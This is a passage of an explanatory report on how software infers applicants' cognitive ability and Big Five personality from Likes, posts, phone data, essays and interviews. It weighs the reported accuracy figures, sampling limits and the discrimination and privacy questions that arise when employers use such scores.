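# Legal and validity limits on AI inference of cognitive ability from online behaviour

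## What is inferred, from what data, and how accuracy is measured

Software can estimate a person's intelligence and personality from their online activity, without a test. Suppose an employer with offices in the United States and the European Union receives 1,000 applications for an office job. For each applicant, it buys an "ability" score from a vendor, whose software calculates the score from the applicant's public posts and Likes (clicks endorsing a page or post on Facebook and similar sites). The employer ranks the applicants by score, selects the top 20% and rejects the other 800.

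Existing technology covers most of what an employer's vendor would need to infer applicants' cognitive ability from their posts. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) describes a prototype built on OpenAI's GPT-4o language model. One software agent turns an applicant's documents into a structured profile, and another searches LinkedIn, GitHub, Instagram, X and the wider web for the same person. The prototype uses the results to check employment history and skills, so the vendor would have to add the step from posts to ability. The vendor would also have to match accounts to people correctly, or an applicant could be scored on the posts of someone with the same name.

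Employers can test applicants' cognitive ability directly, and many do. Fortune (2025) cites a survey by TestGorilla in which half of employers reported using cognitive ability tests in hiring that year. The figure deserves some caution because TestGorilla sells such tests. The appeal of scoring online posts instead is that applicants don't have to do anything.

### Cognitive ability

Cognitive ability is what intelligence tests measure. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, treat "intelligence", "cognitive performance" and "mental ability" as near-synonyms for it. The concept rests on the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 discovery that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on all the others. Psychologists call the common element the general factor, or g. When a varied group of people takes a varied set of tests,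 g accounts for about 40% of the differences in their scores. The rest comes from narrower abilities such as memory or processing speed, from skill at one particular test, and from measurement error, which includes "just having a good day" (Deary et al., 2021).

To measure g well, researchers give people many different tests. *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning* lists 13 for one long-running Scottish study, the Lothian Birth Cohort 1936. The tasks included completing visual patterns, copying designs with blocks, repeating digits backwards, recalling stories and pressing buttons as fast as possible. The researchers then used a statistical model to extract what all the scores had in common. A quicker method is to add up the correct answers on one test with mixed questions. Publishers usually convert the result to the IQ scale, on which the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people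 score between 85 and 115.

The general factor (g) appears reliably, but nobody knows what produces it. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, showed that the same pattern of correlations could arise without a single underlying ability. Deary and colleagues, who study g, write that it is "far from being all that matters" about a person. By using the label "ability", the employer therefore claims more than even a good intelligence test can show.

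Cognitive ability can also be divided into crystallised ability, which is learned knowledge such as vocabulary and general information, and fluid ability, which is reasoning quickly about new problems without relying on prior knowledge. On average, crystallised ability holds up from young adulthood into old age, while fluid ability declines. A person's posts show their vocabulary but contain far less that resembles a timed test of completing abstract patterns.

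### The Big Five

Most psychologists who study personality describe it with five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They measure these by questionnaire. *Big Five personality traits and coping strategies of Italian university students* describes a short version with 15 statements, three for each trait. People rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement fits them. For example, "I worry a lot" measures neuroticism, which this questionnaire calls negative emotionality, and "I am full of energy" measures extraversion.

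Questions about the Big Five personality traits have no right answers, which makes these traits a different kind of quantity from ability. *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* (Vaughan and Birney, 2023) describes personality traits as reflecting typical behaviour and ability traits as reflecting maximum behaviour. A test taker with a job at stake tries hard, but when less is at stake, performance also depends on motivation, conscientiousness and how much the person enjoys thinking. Few people try their hardest when commenting on a holiday photograph, so online records resemble what a personality questionnaire asks about. Estimating ability from those records means inferring how well people could do if they tried from how they usually behave.

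### Who wants to know

Employers want ability scores because the scores predict, to some degree, how well people learn and do a job. Deary and colleagues call intelligence one of the best and cheapest predictors of job performance, with moderate correlations that are somewhat higher for more complex work. Schools have a stronger reason to want the scores, because test scores at about age 11 correlate closely with results in national examinations at 16.

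Advertisers care less about ability itself. According to *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (Hinds and Joinson, 2018), marketers want to know who people are so that they can direct products at the right audience. *Value Faces* (2026) notes that platforms have long analysed messages and patterns of engagement for that purpose, using complex models that they built and ran themselves. Lenders presumably want to know who will repay, so any trait associated with repayment would be useful to them, especially for borrowers with no credit history. Recruiters were already consulting Facebook profiles before anyone offered them a score, according to *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*.

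### Digital traces and the inferred score

Digital traces are records of ordinary online activity, such as Likes, posts, searches, phone logs and chats. Devices and websites usually capture them automatically. Hinds and Joinson distinguish visible traces, such as public tweets, from non-visible ones, such as the sequence of pages a visitor clicked through. Personality researchers call the traces people leave unintentionally "behavioural residue". Some of it is in other people's accounts. Friends tend to resemble each other in age, interests and location, so an analyst can use contacts' records to fill gaps in one person's record, and can score even an applicant who posts almost nothing.

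An inferred score is a model's estimate of a trait, made from digital traces instead of a test. Usually, the developer finds people who have both taken a test and shared their traces, fits a model that links features of the traces to the test results, and checks the model on people whose data were not used to fit it. The developer can then apply it to anyone who leaves similar traces. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), which is about inferring young people's mental health from their online conversations, finds the same structure across work of this kind, with researchers making a prediction from evidence and comparing it with a questionnaire answer or some other outside label. Language models can skip the fitting step and estimate a trait directly from text, but checking the estimate still requires an outside label.

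The employer has no labels for the 1,000 applicants to check the model's predictions against. It has only the vendor's claim that the model worked on other people, who may have differed from these applicants in age, country, language or the sites they used.

### Traits and passing states

A trait is a lasting characteristic of a person; a state is how the person is at the moment. Moods shift from day to day, and even people's Big Five behaviour varies a good deal with the situation, so someone high in extraversion is outgoing more often than others but not all the time. Cognitive ability is relatively stable. Deary and colleagues report a correlation of between 0.6 and 0.7 between the same people's test scores at age 11 and at about 80.

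A person's cognitive performance varies over time. Vaughan and Birney cite research in which people repeated tests of vocabulary, reasoning, memory and speed. One person's results typically varied between sessions by about half as much as results varied between people. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of smartphone typing performance by time awake*, also found variation within individuals when they studied 366 newly qualified doctors whose iPhones logged how fast they typed but not what they typed. Typing speed rose at first, peaked about seven and a half hours after waking, and had clearly dropped by about fifteen hours. The changes were small, around a tenth of a standard deviation (a standard measure of spread) either side of each doctor's own average, but they followed the same pattern as laboratory tests of fatigue.

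*Keying Into Cognition* uses the same kind of keyboard data to estimate processing speed and executive function (the capacity to plan and to switch between tasks) in people with mood disorders. Slow typing can therefore indicate either fatigue or slower processing. A model needs records from many days and hours to tell them apart, and an applicant who posts mainly after night shifts may look less able just because they are tired.

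### Correlation, and what r squared means

Researchers usually report the accuracy of an inferred score as its correlation (r) with another measure. r ranges from -1 to 1. At 1 the two measures rise together in a perfect straight line, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at -1 one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises.

Suppose that five of the employer's applicants also sit an ordinary intelligence test.

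| Applicant | Test score | Inferred score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 |
| B | 95 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 110 |
| D | 105 | 95 |
| E | 110 | 105 |

Both columns average 100. Subtracting 100 from each person's test score and inferred score, then multiplying the two results, gives 100, 0, 0, -25 and 50, which add up to 125. Perfect agreement would have given 250, so r is 125 divided by 250, or 0.5.

Squaring r gives 0.25, the share of variation in one measure that the other "explains" in a statistical sense, not necessarily a causal one. Someone who knew nothing about these five people would do best to guess 100 for everybody, and the squared errors of those guesses add up to 250. The best straight-line guess from the inferred score is halfway between 100 and that score. These guesses reduce the total by a quarter, to 187.5.

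The employer's rule accepts the top 20% by inferred score, which is one of the five people. It picks C, whose test result is exactly average, and rejects E, who did best on the test, even though inferred scores and test results have a correlation of 0.5.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are when it is repeated or when its two halves are compared. The 15-statement questionnaire has reliabilities between 0.60 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect consistency. These are low but unsurprising with three statements per trait. Low reliability in a label limits how strongly any model's predictions can correlate with it. If the label's reliability is 0.65, even a perfect estimate of the underlying trait would correlate with the label at only about 0.81, the square root of 0.65.

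Criterion validity is evidence that a score predicts an outcome of interest, such as job performance. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts the correlation between ability test scores and job performance at 0.22 in data from this century, down from 0.51 in an influential 1998 estimate. On the newer figure, test scores explain about 5% of the variance in job performance, compared with about 26% on the older one.

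Construct validity is evidence that a score measures the trait it is named after. An inferred ability score should agree closely with ability tests and less closely with other measures, such as years of schooling or fluency in English. It lacks construct validity if it misses much of the trait or also reflects other traits or circumstances.

Validity in testing applies to a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use, and evidence for one use does not carry over to another. The main American guidance, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, is published jointly by three professional bodies. One of them, the National Council on Measurement in Education, calls it the gold standard for testing worldwide on its *Testing Standards* page. An employer using a vendor's score needs separate evidence that the score tracks ability and that it predicts performance in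 the job.

A correlation between an inferred score and a cognitive test doesn't show that the score predicts job performance well, though a vendor may be tempted to let the buyer assume it does. Suppose the inferred score correlates at 0.5 with the test, the test correlates at 0.22 with job performance, and the inferred score has no other connection with performance. The inferred score then correlates at only 0.11 with performance (0.5 × 0.22) and explains about 1% of the variance in it. The real figure could be higher, because posts might also reveal conscientiousness or relevant experience. But the additional predictive power would then come from something other than cognitive ability, and the score would be mislabelled.

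### The two legal questions

Discrimination law largely determines whether an employer may use the score to choose among applicants. In the United States the central doctrine is disparate impact, under which an employer whose neutral practice affects protected groups unequally must show that the practice is related to the job. Whether the vendor may compute the score at all depends on data protection law in Europe and on privacy and consumer-reporting law in the United States. A score can meet one set of rules and fail the other. It may predict performance well but rest on data the vendor had no right to process, or it may be computed with every applicant's consent but shut out one group for reasons unrelated to the work.

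## Predicting ability and personality from Likes, posts and phones

A vendor can build an ability score with a method that researchers used on Facebook Likes in 2013 and have since applied to posts, photographs and phone records. The estimates are better than chance, and their correlations with test scores mostly fall between 0.2 and 0.4. Dozens of studies support that range for personality, but only a few have examined cognitive ability, and three of those used the same pool of Facebook volunteers.

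### The standard method

Most studies in the field follow the procedure described in *Predicting Individual Characteristics from Digital Traces on Social Media* (Settanni, Azucar and Marengo, 2018), a review of 38 papers. The best-known example is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), whose numbers illustrate each step.

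Kosinski and colleagues studied 58,466 American volunteers who shared their Likes through myPersonality, a Facebook application that Stillwell owned. Of these, 54,373 had completed a personality questionnaire, but only 1,350 had taken an intelligence test, Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, in which people complete visual patterns.

The researchers then arrange the traces in a table with one row per person and one column per feature. Here the features were 55,814 different Likes. A cell held 1 if the person had clicked that Like and 0 if not. About 10 million of the 3.3 billion cells held a 1.

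The table of Likes can't usefully predict intelligence directly, because with 55,814 columns and only 1,350 tested people, a regression can match almost any set of test scores exactly, even random ones. Kosinski and colleagues therefore used singular-value decomposition, which replaces many columns with a few weighted combinations of them. For example, if everyone who Likes one band also Likes another, a single column can hold the information in both. They kept the 100 most informative combinations, called components, so that each person was described by 100 numbers. This step needs no test scores, so data from volunteers who had never taken the intelligence test also helped to shape the components.

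**Fitting a regression.** The model for intelligence is a weighted sum:

estimated score = a + b₁C₁ + b₂C₂ + … + b₁₀₀C₁₀₀

The C values are one person's components. The software sets a and the b weights to minimize the squared errors across the tested volunteers. For attributes with two categories, such as sex, the researchers used logistic regression, which produces a probability instead of a score.

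A model can look accurate only because it has fitted chance patterns in its own sample. Kosinski and colleagues guarded against this with ten-fold cross-validation. They split the volunteers into ten groups, fitted the model on nine, predicted the tenth, and repeated the process until they had predicted every group. For intelligence, they fitted the model on about 1,215 people and predicted about 135 in each round. Other researchers use the simpler holdout method, in which they set aside one group at the start and test the finished model on it once.

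### What Likes predicted in 2013

Predicted and actual values correlated at 0.39 for intelligence, 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and about 0.30 for each of the other three Big Five traits.

Likes predicted intelligence scores with a correlation of 0.39, which means they explained about 15% of the variation. Kosinski and colleagues compared their results with each test's reliability, measured as the correlation between two sittings by the same person. For most traits, the accuracy of the prediction was about half the reliability, which implies a reliability of roughly 0.8 for the intelligence test. Someone's first score on that test therefore predicts their second far better than their Likes do. Noise in the test explains little of this gap, since correcting for it raises the correlation only from 0.39 to about 0.44 (0.39 divided by the square root of 0.78).

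Openness looked like an exception because the prediction reached 0.43, close to the test's reliability of 0.50. The researchers concluded that Likes were roughly as informative as the questionnaire itself. This comparison makes Likes look more informative than they are, because 0.50 is a low reliability and the questionnaire had only 20 items for all five traits.

The Likes that best predicted high intelligence included "Thunderstorms", "The Colbert Report", "Science" and "Curly Fries". Those that best predicted low intelligence included "Sephora", "I Love Being A Mom", "Harley Davidson" and "Lady Antebellum". A Like such as "Curly Fries" can help predict high intelligence without any causal link, as long as people who clicked it tended to score higher within this group of users at that time. Few predictions relied on Likes that openly declared an attribute. For example, fewer than 5% of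 the users whom the researchers labelled as gay had Liked an explicitly gay group. The model inferred orientation mostly from popular Likes such as "Britney Spears".

Likes predicted race and sex much better than intelligence. For race and sex, Kosinski and colleagues reported the area under the curve (AUC), which for race is the probability that the model correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of one African American and one white user. The AUC was 0.95 for race, which the researchers had coded by looking at 7,000 profile pictures, and 0.93 for sex. The abstract describes the race result as correct discrimination "in 95% of cases", which is easy to misread as 95% of people labelled correctly. If the model's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to labelling about 88% of each group correctly. If the groups are also the same size, it is equivalent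 to a correlation of about 0.76, nearly twice the figure for intelligence.

Likes and posts also predicted income, at up to r = 0.43 in a sample of 2,623 Americans, according to *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*. A model trained to infer ability from these data can therefore draw on information about race, sex and income.

### The other evidence on ability

Settanni and colleagues pooled the three studies of intelligence they found and got a correlation of r = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.38). The studies used Likes (0.39, the 2013 result), profile pictures from 7,000 people (0.27) and activity statistics from 395 people (0.20). All three drew their participants from myPersonality, used Raven's test and had Stillwell as an author. Settanni and colleagues treated them as independent because each analysed a different kind of trace. The pooled figure is better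 read as an average over three kinds of trace from one self-selected population than as a finding confirmed by three separate teams. The meta-analysis found no sign of publication bias, but tests for it can detect little with only three results.

A correlation of 0.29 would give the employer a modest gain. If its 1,000 applicants vary in ability as much as the general population, and ability and score both follow bell curves, the 200 with the highest inferred scores would average about 6 IQ points above the whole pool. With a perfect measure of ability, the top 200 would average 21 points above the pool.

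*Generalizable prediction of academic performance from short texts on social media* (Smirnov, 2019) provides evidence from outside myPersonality. It used a panel of students in Russia who had taken PISA, the international school test, in 2012. Of the 3,483 who agreed to share data from VK, a Russian social network, 2,468 had usable public posts. The study predicted PISA reading scores, which measure a school-taught skill and not general ability, although the two are related.

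Smirnov compressed text instead of Likes. Software analysed 1.9 billion words of VK posts and gave each word an embedding, a list of 300 numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways. Smirnov averaged the embeddings of all the words in a post, and a linear regression predicted the author's reading score from the resulting 300 numbers. Each person's estimate was the average of the predictions from their posts. To check the model, Smirnov predicted each student's score with a version fitted on all the other students.

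The estimates correlated with the reading scores at 0.42, compared with 0.28 for a simpler model that used weighted counts of common words. Embeddings helped because they carry information from text that has no test scores attached. If the tested students who use words from the Harry Potter books tend to do well, the model will give a high score to a post containing "Newt", even if no tested student ever wrote that word. High-scoring vocabulary included English words, authors' names and physics terms. Spelling mistakes and words about horoscopes, military service, car accidents and computer games scored low.

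The model also worked for people other than the students Smirnov trained it on. Smirnov applied it to the posts of 115,804 people who said on VK that they attended one of Russia's 100 largest universities, and averaged the estimates for each university. These averages explained 69% of the variation in the universities' entrance exam scores, although that exam is a different test from PISA. Averages based on tweets instead of VK posts explained 26%. Most of the drop was probably due to the smaller sample (2,836 people, or about 28 per university), because VK posts from the same people predicted the scores no better.

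The 69% applies to institutions, though a vendor could present it as the model's accuracy for individuals. Averaging over a thousand people cancels most of the errors in their individual estimates, but an employer choosing among applicants doesn't get that benefit. Smirnov had examination results only as averages for schools and universities, so the study shows that rankings of institutions transfer to new people and a new platform, but not how accurately the model would score one new person there. The transfer still matters for privacy, because a vendor can train a model on a site whose users have taken tests and then apply it to people on a site where nobody has.

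### Recent studies of ability

Studies that predict ability in the general population are still rare. Sust, Bergmann and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Beats, Deep Thoughts?*, counted "only a handful" that had tried to do so from naturally occurring digital data. In their own study, an app logged the music that German volunteers played on their phones over five months. The researchers described each person's listening with 215 features, such as song tempo, emotional words in the lyrics and the number of songs played. The participants also took a 20-item intelligence test on their phones.

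A linear model showed no reliable relationship between music and ability. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and can capture more complicated patterns, showed a small one, mostly from the lyrics. The analysis included only 185 people, so each round of cross-validation tested the model on 37 of them. Sust and colleagues describe their results as initial evidence, and an employer could not justify rejecting anyone on that basis.

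*Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* (Panfilova and Turdakov, 2024) also used VK data, from 1,358 adults who took a Raven's test of reasoning and a test of verbal ability. The neural networks predicted verbal ability better than reasoning. Average word length was an influential feature for verbal ability, and the numbers of posts, friends, likes and comments were among the influential features for reasoning.

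Much of the recent phone research concerns illness. *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Cognitive Impairment from Passive Smartphone Sensing* (2025) reviews studies in which people with poorer cognitive performance held keys down longer when typing, and people with cognitive impairment called the same contacts more often. *Keying Into Cognition* found that regularity in typing patterns improved its predictions for people with mood disorders. Impairment can change behaviour a good deal, but an employer wants to rank healthy applicants, whose differences are smaller. A model's success at detecting impairment is therefore poor evidence that it can rank them.

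### Personality, where the evidence is larger

Researchers have studied the Big Five far more often, mainly because questionnaires are quick to fill in. Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, cover most of this work. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) pooled studies from several platforms. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) covered only Facebook and found an average correlation of 0.34 across 23 studies. *Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data* (Marengo, Elhai and Montag, 2023) combined 21 studies of phone records.

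| Trait | Social media | Facebook only | Smartphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Agreeableness | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Neuroticism | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Extraversion is the easiest trait to predict from phones, and call and text logs are the most useful data for it, which makes sense because sociable people call and text more. The first two columns agree closely partly because their sources overlap. Fourteen of the 21 papers on Facebook that Marengo and Montag used had already appeared in the 2018 review, and 17 of their 23 studies drew on myPersonality. Marengo and Montag concluded that predictions of this accuracy are useful for describing groups but not for assessing individuals. Two short questionnaires on the same trait typically correlate at about 0.75, more than twice the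 correlation for the predictions.

People judged personality more accurately than computers did in Hinds and Joinson's 2024 review, *Digital data and personality*. Across 30 samples in which people rated others, the pooled correlations with self-reports ranged from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. For computer predictions, the pooled correlation across 42 studies was 0.30. Marengo and Montag, however, cite a well-known 2015 study of Facebook Likes as evidence that computers judge personality better than friends and relatives do. Both findings can be true, because the 2015 model was one of the most accurate in the literature, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.51, while the 2024 figure averages strong and weak models. The human and computer figures in the 2024 review also come from different studies of different people, so the gap between them is only a rough guide.

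### Why accuracy levels off

More data about a person improves the estimate, but each addition helps less. Kosinski and colleagues studied 500 people with at least 300 Likes each and found that a single Like gave some information about age, sex and openness, while later Likes added progressively less. Smirnov measured the same effect with posts among students who had at least 20. The model's predictions correlated with reading scores at 0.24 when it used one post and 0.54 when it used 20.

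Smirnov's two results allow a rough projection. Suppose that every post contains the same steady signal about its author plus some random noise, and that the model averages over n posts. Then r² = L × n / (n + k), where L is the limit that r² approaches and k reflects how noisy each post is. The two results give L ≈ 0.38 and k ≈ 5.7. On this model, 40 posts would raise the correlation to 0.57 and 100 posts to 0.60, but it would never pass about 0.61, because averaging removes noise without adding information that the posts lack.

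Noise in the test scores explains little of the gap between these correlations and 1, as the correction to the 2013 figure showed. Most of the gap probably exists because behaviour depends on many things besides psychological traits. Whether someone Likes a motorcycle brand, for example, also depends on their age, sex, income, friends and home town, and on what Facebook happened to show them. Azucar and colleagues note that their results match the "correlational upper-limit" that psychologists have long observed when they predict personality from behaviour of any kind.

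Combining different kinds of data helps more than collecting more of one kind. In the analysis by Marengo and Montag, correlations were about 0.24 higher in studies that used several types of data than in studies that used one. They were also about 0.24 higher in studies that included demographic information, such as age and sex. Employers are unlikely to want the improvement from demographic information, because using an applicant's age or sex to make a score more accurate could lead to a discrimination claim.

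### What samples and selective reporting do to the figures

Small studies produce erratic results. Among the Facebook studies with fewer than 1,000 participants, correlations for individual traits ranged from -0.35 to 0.77. Two of these studies, with 537 and 250 people, reported correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8 for nearly every trait, but neither tested its model on new people. Most correlations from samples above 1,000 were between 0.15 and 0.45. Marengo and Montag found no significant difference overall between studies that validated their models and studies that didn't, but with so few studies and such varied methods, a real difference would be hard to detect.

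Choosing the best result from each study inflates the average. For the smartphone meta-analysis, Marengo and colleagues took the strongest association that each study reported, whether positive or negative. In 17 of the 21 studies, this was the correlation between a trait and a single feature, such as the total length of incoming calls. If a study of 100 people measures 20 features unrelated to a trait and to each other, the strongest will typically correlate with the trait at about 0.2 by chance. That is close to the pooled figures for four of the five traits. The real relationships are unlikely to be zero, because studies that combined many features in one model generally found higher correlations, but the exact figures are unreliable.

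Publication bias, the tendency to publish striking results and leave weak ones unpublished, has a similar effect. Marengo and colleagues found signs of it in the phone studies, where smaller samples gave larger correlations. The Facebook studies showed the opposite pattern, with more precise studies reporting higher accuracy, perhaps because models improve when trained on data from more people.

Panfilova and Turdakov set aside 12% of their usable profiles as a control sample, then chose the best version of each network partly by its error on that sample. Because the control sample helped to choose the models, the accuracy measured on it will tend to be higher than their accuracy on new people.

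Volunteers also differ from job applicants. The myPersonality users were 26 years old on average, 62% were women, and all had chosen to install an app connected with psychological testing. Applicants for one office job probably vary less in ability than volunteers from the whole country, particularly if the job requires a degree, and this lowers the correlation. If the applicants' abilities varied 70% as much as the volunteers' did, the 2013 correlation of 0.39 would fall to about 0.28, with no change in the model.

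Many people leave too little data to score, and researchers usually drop them before calculating accuracy. In the Russian school study, 29% of the students who shared their accounts had no usable posts. Panfilova and Turdakov could use only 640 of their 1,358 profiles for the main analysis, and Sust and colleagues excluded 195 people who had taken the intelligence test but played no music on their phones. At these rates, between 300 and 530 of the employer's 1,000 applicants would have no usable record. The vendor would have to leave them unscored or guess, and the accuracy figures in its brochure would apply only to applicants with usable records.

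## What language models add

A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can estimate a person's traits from a few hundred words of their writing, sometimes much more accurately than models built on Likes or word counts. In the strongest published result for cognitive ability, estimates from essays that British children wrote at school on a set topic explained 57% of the variation in test scores, compared with about 15% for Facebook Likes in 2013. Results are much weaker for social media posts, which are what the employer's vendor has, and AI writing tools are now changing what can be inferred about people from their posts.

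### Two ways to get a score from text

One method is to turn the text into numbers and train a regression on them. Smirnov's Russian model did a simple version of this by averaging the embeddings, or lists of numbers, of single words. Averaging ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get identical numbers. A language model produces one embedding for a whole passage, and that embedding depends on how the words fit together. The developer then trains the regression to predict test scores from these embeddings, leaving the language model unchanged.

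The other method, zero-shot scoring, is to ask the model for a rating without giving it any scored examples. *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* includes a typical prompt. The prompt assigns GPT-4o the role of an expert psychologist, lists what each Big Five trait covers (order and self-discipline for conscientiousness, for example), gives a person's answers to five questions and asks for a score from 1 to 5 for each trait. The rating depends on what the model learned in its general training about how anxious or orderly people talk.

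Zero-shot scoring is risky when vendors use it because it takes so little effort. A developer who trains a regression has test scores to check it against, but one who writes a prompt can sell the resulting scores without ever comparing them with test results.

Developers can also fine-tune a language model, which means adjusting the model's own internal weights with scored examples. This needs test scores too.

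### What 250 words from an 11-year-old reveal

In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, Wolfram (2025) used the embedding method on a British study that began with 17,415 children born in a single week of 1958. At age 11 the children wrote an essay on the theme "Imagine you are 25", and the study's staff later transcribed 10,511 of them. The essays averaged about 250 words. The children also took ability tests, and their teachers rated their general knowledge, number work, use of books, speaking and behaviour. Wolfram calculated genetic scores from blood samples that many participants gave in 2002. These scores add up the small statistical effects of many DNA variants that earlier research had linked to 33 traits, including education and income.

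OpenAI's embedding model converted each essay into 1,536 numbers. Wolfram added several hundred older measures of vocabulary, sentiment, readability, and spelling and grammar errors, then discarded the features that didn't help. The final prediction was a weighted average of estimates from several kinds of model, from a plain regression to a random forest. Wolfram tested everything by ten-fold cross-validation. The table shows the share of variation that each source explained.

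| Outcome | Essay alone | Teachers' ratings | Genetic scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| General cognitive ability, age 11 | 57% | 62% | 15% |
| Reading, age 11 | 59% | 57% | 14% |
| Mathematics, age 11 | 55% | 57% | 16% |
| Verbal ability, age 11 | 55% | 57% | 13% |
| Non-verbal ability, age 11 | 37% | 45% | 11% |
| Reading, age 16 | 58% | 56% | 15% |
| Mathematics, age 16 | 55% | 62% | 17% |
| Highest education reached by age 33 | 26% | 29% | 19% |

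The essay alone explained 57% of the variation in general ability (a correlation of about 0.75), while the genetic scores explained only 15%. The essay predicted nearly as well as ratings from the children's teachers, and slightly better for reading.

A model that combined the essay, the teachers' ratings and the genetic scores explained 70% of the variation in ability, which is a correlation of about 0.84. Wolfram notes that this approaches the agreement between two sittings of a standard intelligence test. Almost all of the gain over the essay alone came from the teachers' ratings, and the genetic scores added very little. A vendor that quotes the 70% for a product that only processes text is claiming accuracy that depended on teachers' knowledge of each child.

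The combined model explained 38% of the variation in the highest education people had reached by age 33, compared with 26% for the essay alone and 12% for parents' education. Personality-like traits were much harder to predict, with the essay explaining 8% of the variation in motivation at school and 3% in anxious or withdrawn behaviour.

If the correlation of 0.75 carried over to the 1,000 applicants, the 200 with the highest scores would average about 16 IQ points above the whole pool, compared with about 6 points at the accuracy of the earlier social media studies. There are several reasons to doubt that the correlation would carry over.

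- Applicants for one job are more alike than these children, who were a nearly complete slice of the population. At 70% of the children's spread in ability, the correlation would be about 0.63.
- The children were all the same age and wrote on the same theme, so differences in their essays reflected the children more than the circumstances.
- Children of 11 differ widely in basic literacy, which shows up clearly in 250 words. Adults who apply for office jobs mostly spell and punctuate adequately.
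- Wolfram warns that results from people born in Britain in 1958 may not apply to pupils elsewhere or today.

The essays also explained 59% of the variation in reading but only 37% of the variation in non-verbal reasoning. A score from text is therefore partly a literacy score, even when it is labelled general ability.

Earlier attempts to predict psychological traits and school achievement from text had explained only 5% to 10% of the variation, according to Wolfram. The closest precedent used about 240,000 admission essays from 60,000 applicants to the University of California. The essays explained up to 49% of the variation in scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and 16% of the variation in household income. Adults' writing can therefore be a strong predictor of test results, at least when it is written for university admission, but it also contains information about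 family income.

### Interviews and chatbots

An employer could apply the same methods to an interview. For a master's thesis at Auburn University, *From Small Talk to Smart Talk*, Everett (2025) developed a chatbot to infer cognitive ability and intellect, a self-reported personality trait that is roughly an interest in ideas and confidence in handling them. Everett trained the models on data from 457 employed adults recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, and tested them on 224 college students. The chatbot asked general interview questions and some about intellect and openness. Some of the students typed their answers into an online form instead of chatting.

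Everett found that the scores had good split-half reliability and agreed acceptably with the tests and questionnaires they were meant to match. The scores separated the two overall traits acceptably but did poorly at separating the narrower components within each trait. They were moderately related to some outcomes, and in some analyses they improved prediction beyond the questionnaires. Everett tested the scores on a different kind of person from the training sample, which makes these results more credible than cross-validation within one group would. Auburn has embargoed the thesis until December 2028, so the size of the correlations is not yet public.

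In *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?*, Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025) trained models on video interviews to predict general mental ability, verbal ability and intellect as strangers perceived it. What people said predicted these best, and adding tone of voice or visible behaviour did not improve the predictions. However, the three models picked up much the same behaviour, and the evidence for their validity was mixed. For example, the model of perceived intellect did not clearly separate intellect from other traits.

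Recorded speech also predicts some abilities better than others. *Towards a speech-based digital biomarker for cognitive impairment* predicted test results from recordings of people describing a picture. The recordings explained 27% of the variation in language scores, 13% in executive function, 5% in speed and 4% in memory.

In a 2026 competition, a system that assessed cognitive ability from video interviews did slightly worse than a simple model that used only gender, age, education and work experience. The organisers supplied interviews in which 644 people answered six questions, and a label of low, medium or high cognitive ability for each person, based on psychological tests. *Frozen Multimodal Embeddings for AI-Assisted Interview Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Ability* (Hung, Suen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which combined embeddings of the video, the sound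 and the transcript. It chose the right label for 34 of the 64 people used for checking, while the simple model chose correctly for 37.

In this comparison, the interviews gave the system no visible advantage over four background facts that an employer could read on an application form. The gap of three people could easily be chance, so the result does not prove that those facts predict better than interviews. Hung and colleagues concluded that the data probably contained shortcuts, meaning links between people's backgrounds and their labels that a model can exploit without assessing their reasoning. They advised against treating their score as evidence that the system could infer ability.

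### Answers to questions about something else

A second Auburn study, Li's (2026) doctoral dissertation *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance*, reused transcripts from a chatbot that had asked 133 people about their vocational interests. It is more relevant to online behaviour because the transcripts, like online posts, weren't answers to questions about intelligence. The participants had also filled in questionnaires on personality, intellect and emotional intelligence, and Li scored the transcripts for these traits using both existing trained models and large language models.

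Scores for personality and intellect were about as reliable as scores from questions designed to measure those traits, and they agreed with the questionnaires about as well, sometimes better. The trained models did less well on emotional intelligence, but the large language models did better on it and separated the traits more clearly overall. A conversation about careers can therefore reveal traits that nobody asked about, and ordinary chats with an AI assistant could too.

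Li's results have two limitations that matter to the employer. Participants described their own intellect, so the dissertation doesn't show that tested cognitive ability can be inferred from unrelated answers. The sample of 133 people is also small for showing that two sets of questions work equally well. A correlation of 0.30 in a sample of that size has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.45, so a substantial loss of accuracy could go unnoticed.

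Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, used a larger sample and found that the question does matter. Writing prompts designed to bring out a particular trait worked better than generic ones because people wrote more that was relevant to the trait. The two findings may be compatible, since questions about vocational interests invite people to describe what they enjoy and how they like to work, which is close to what a personality questionnaire covers. A post about a football result gives a model much less relevant information.

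### Ratings without training data

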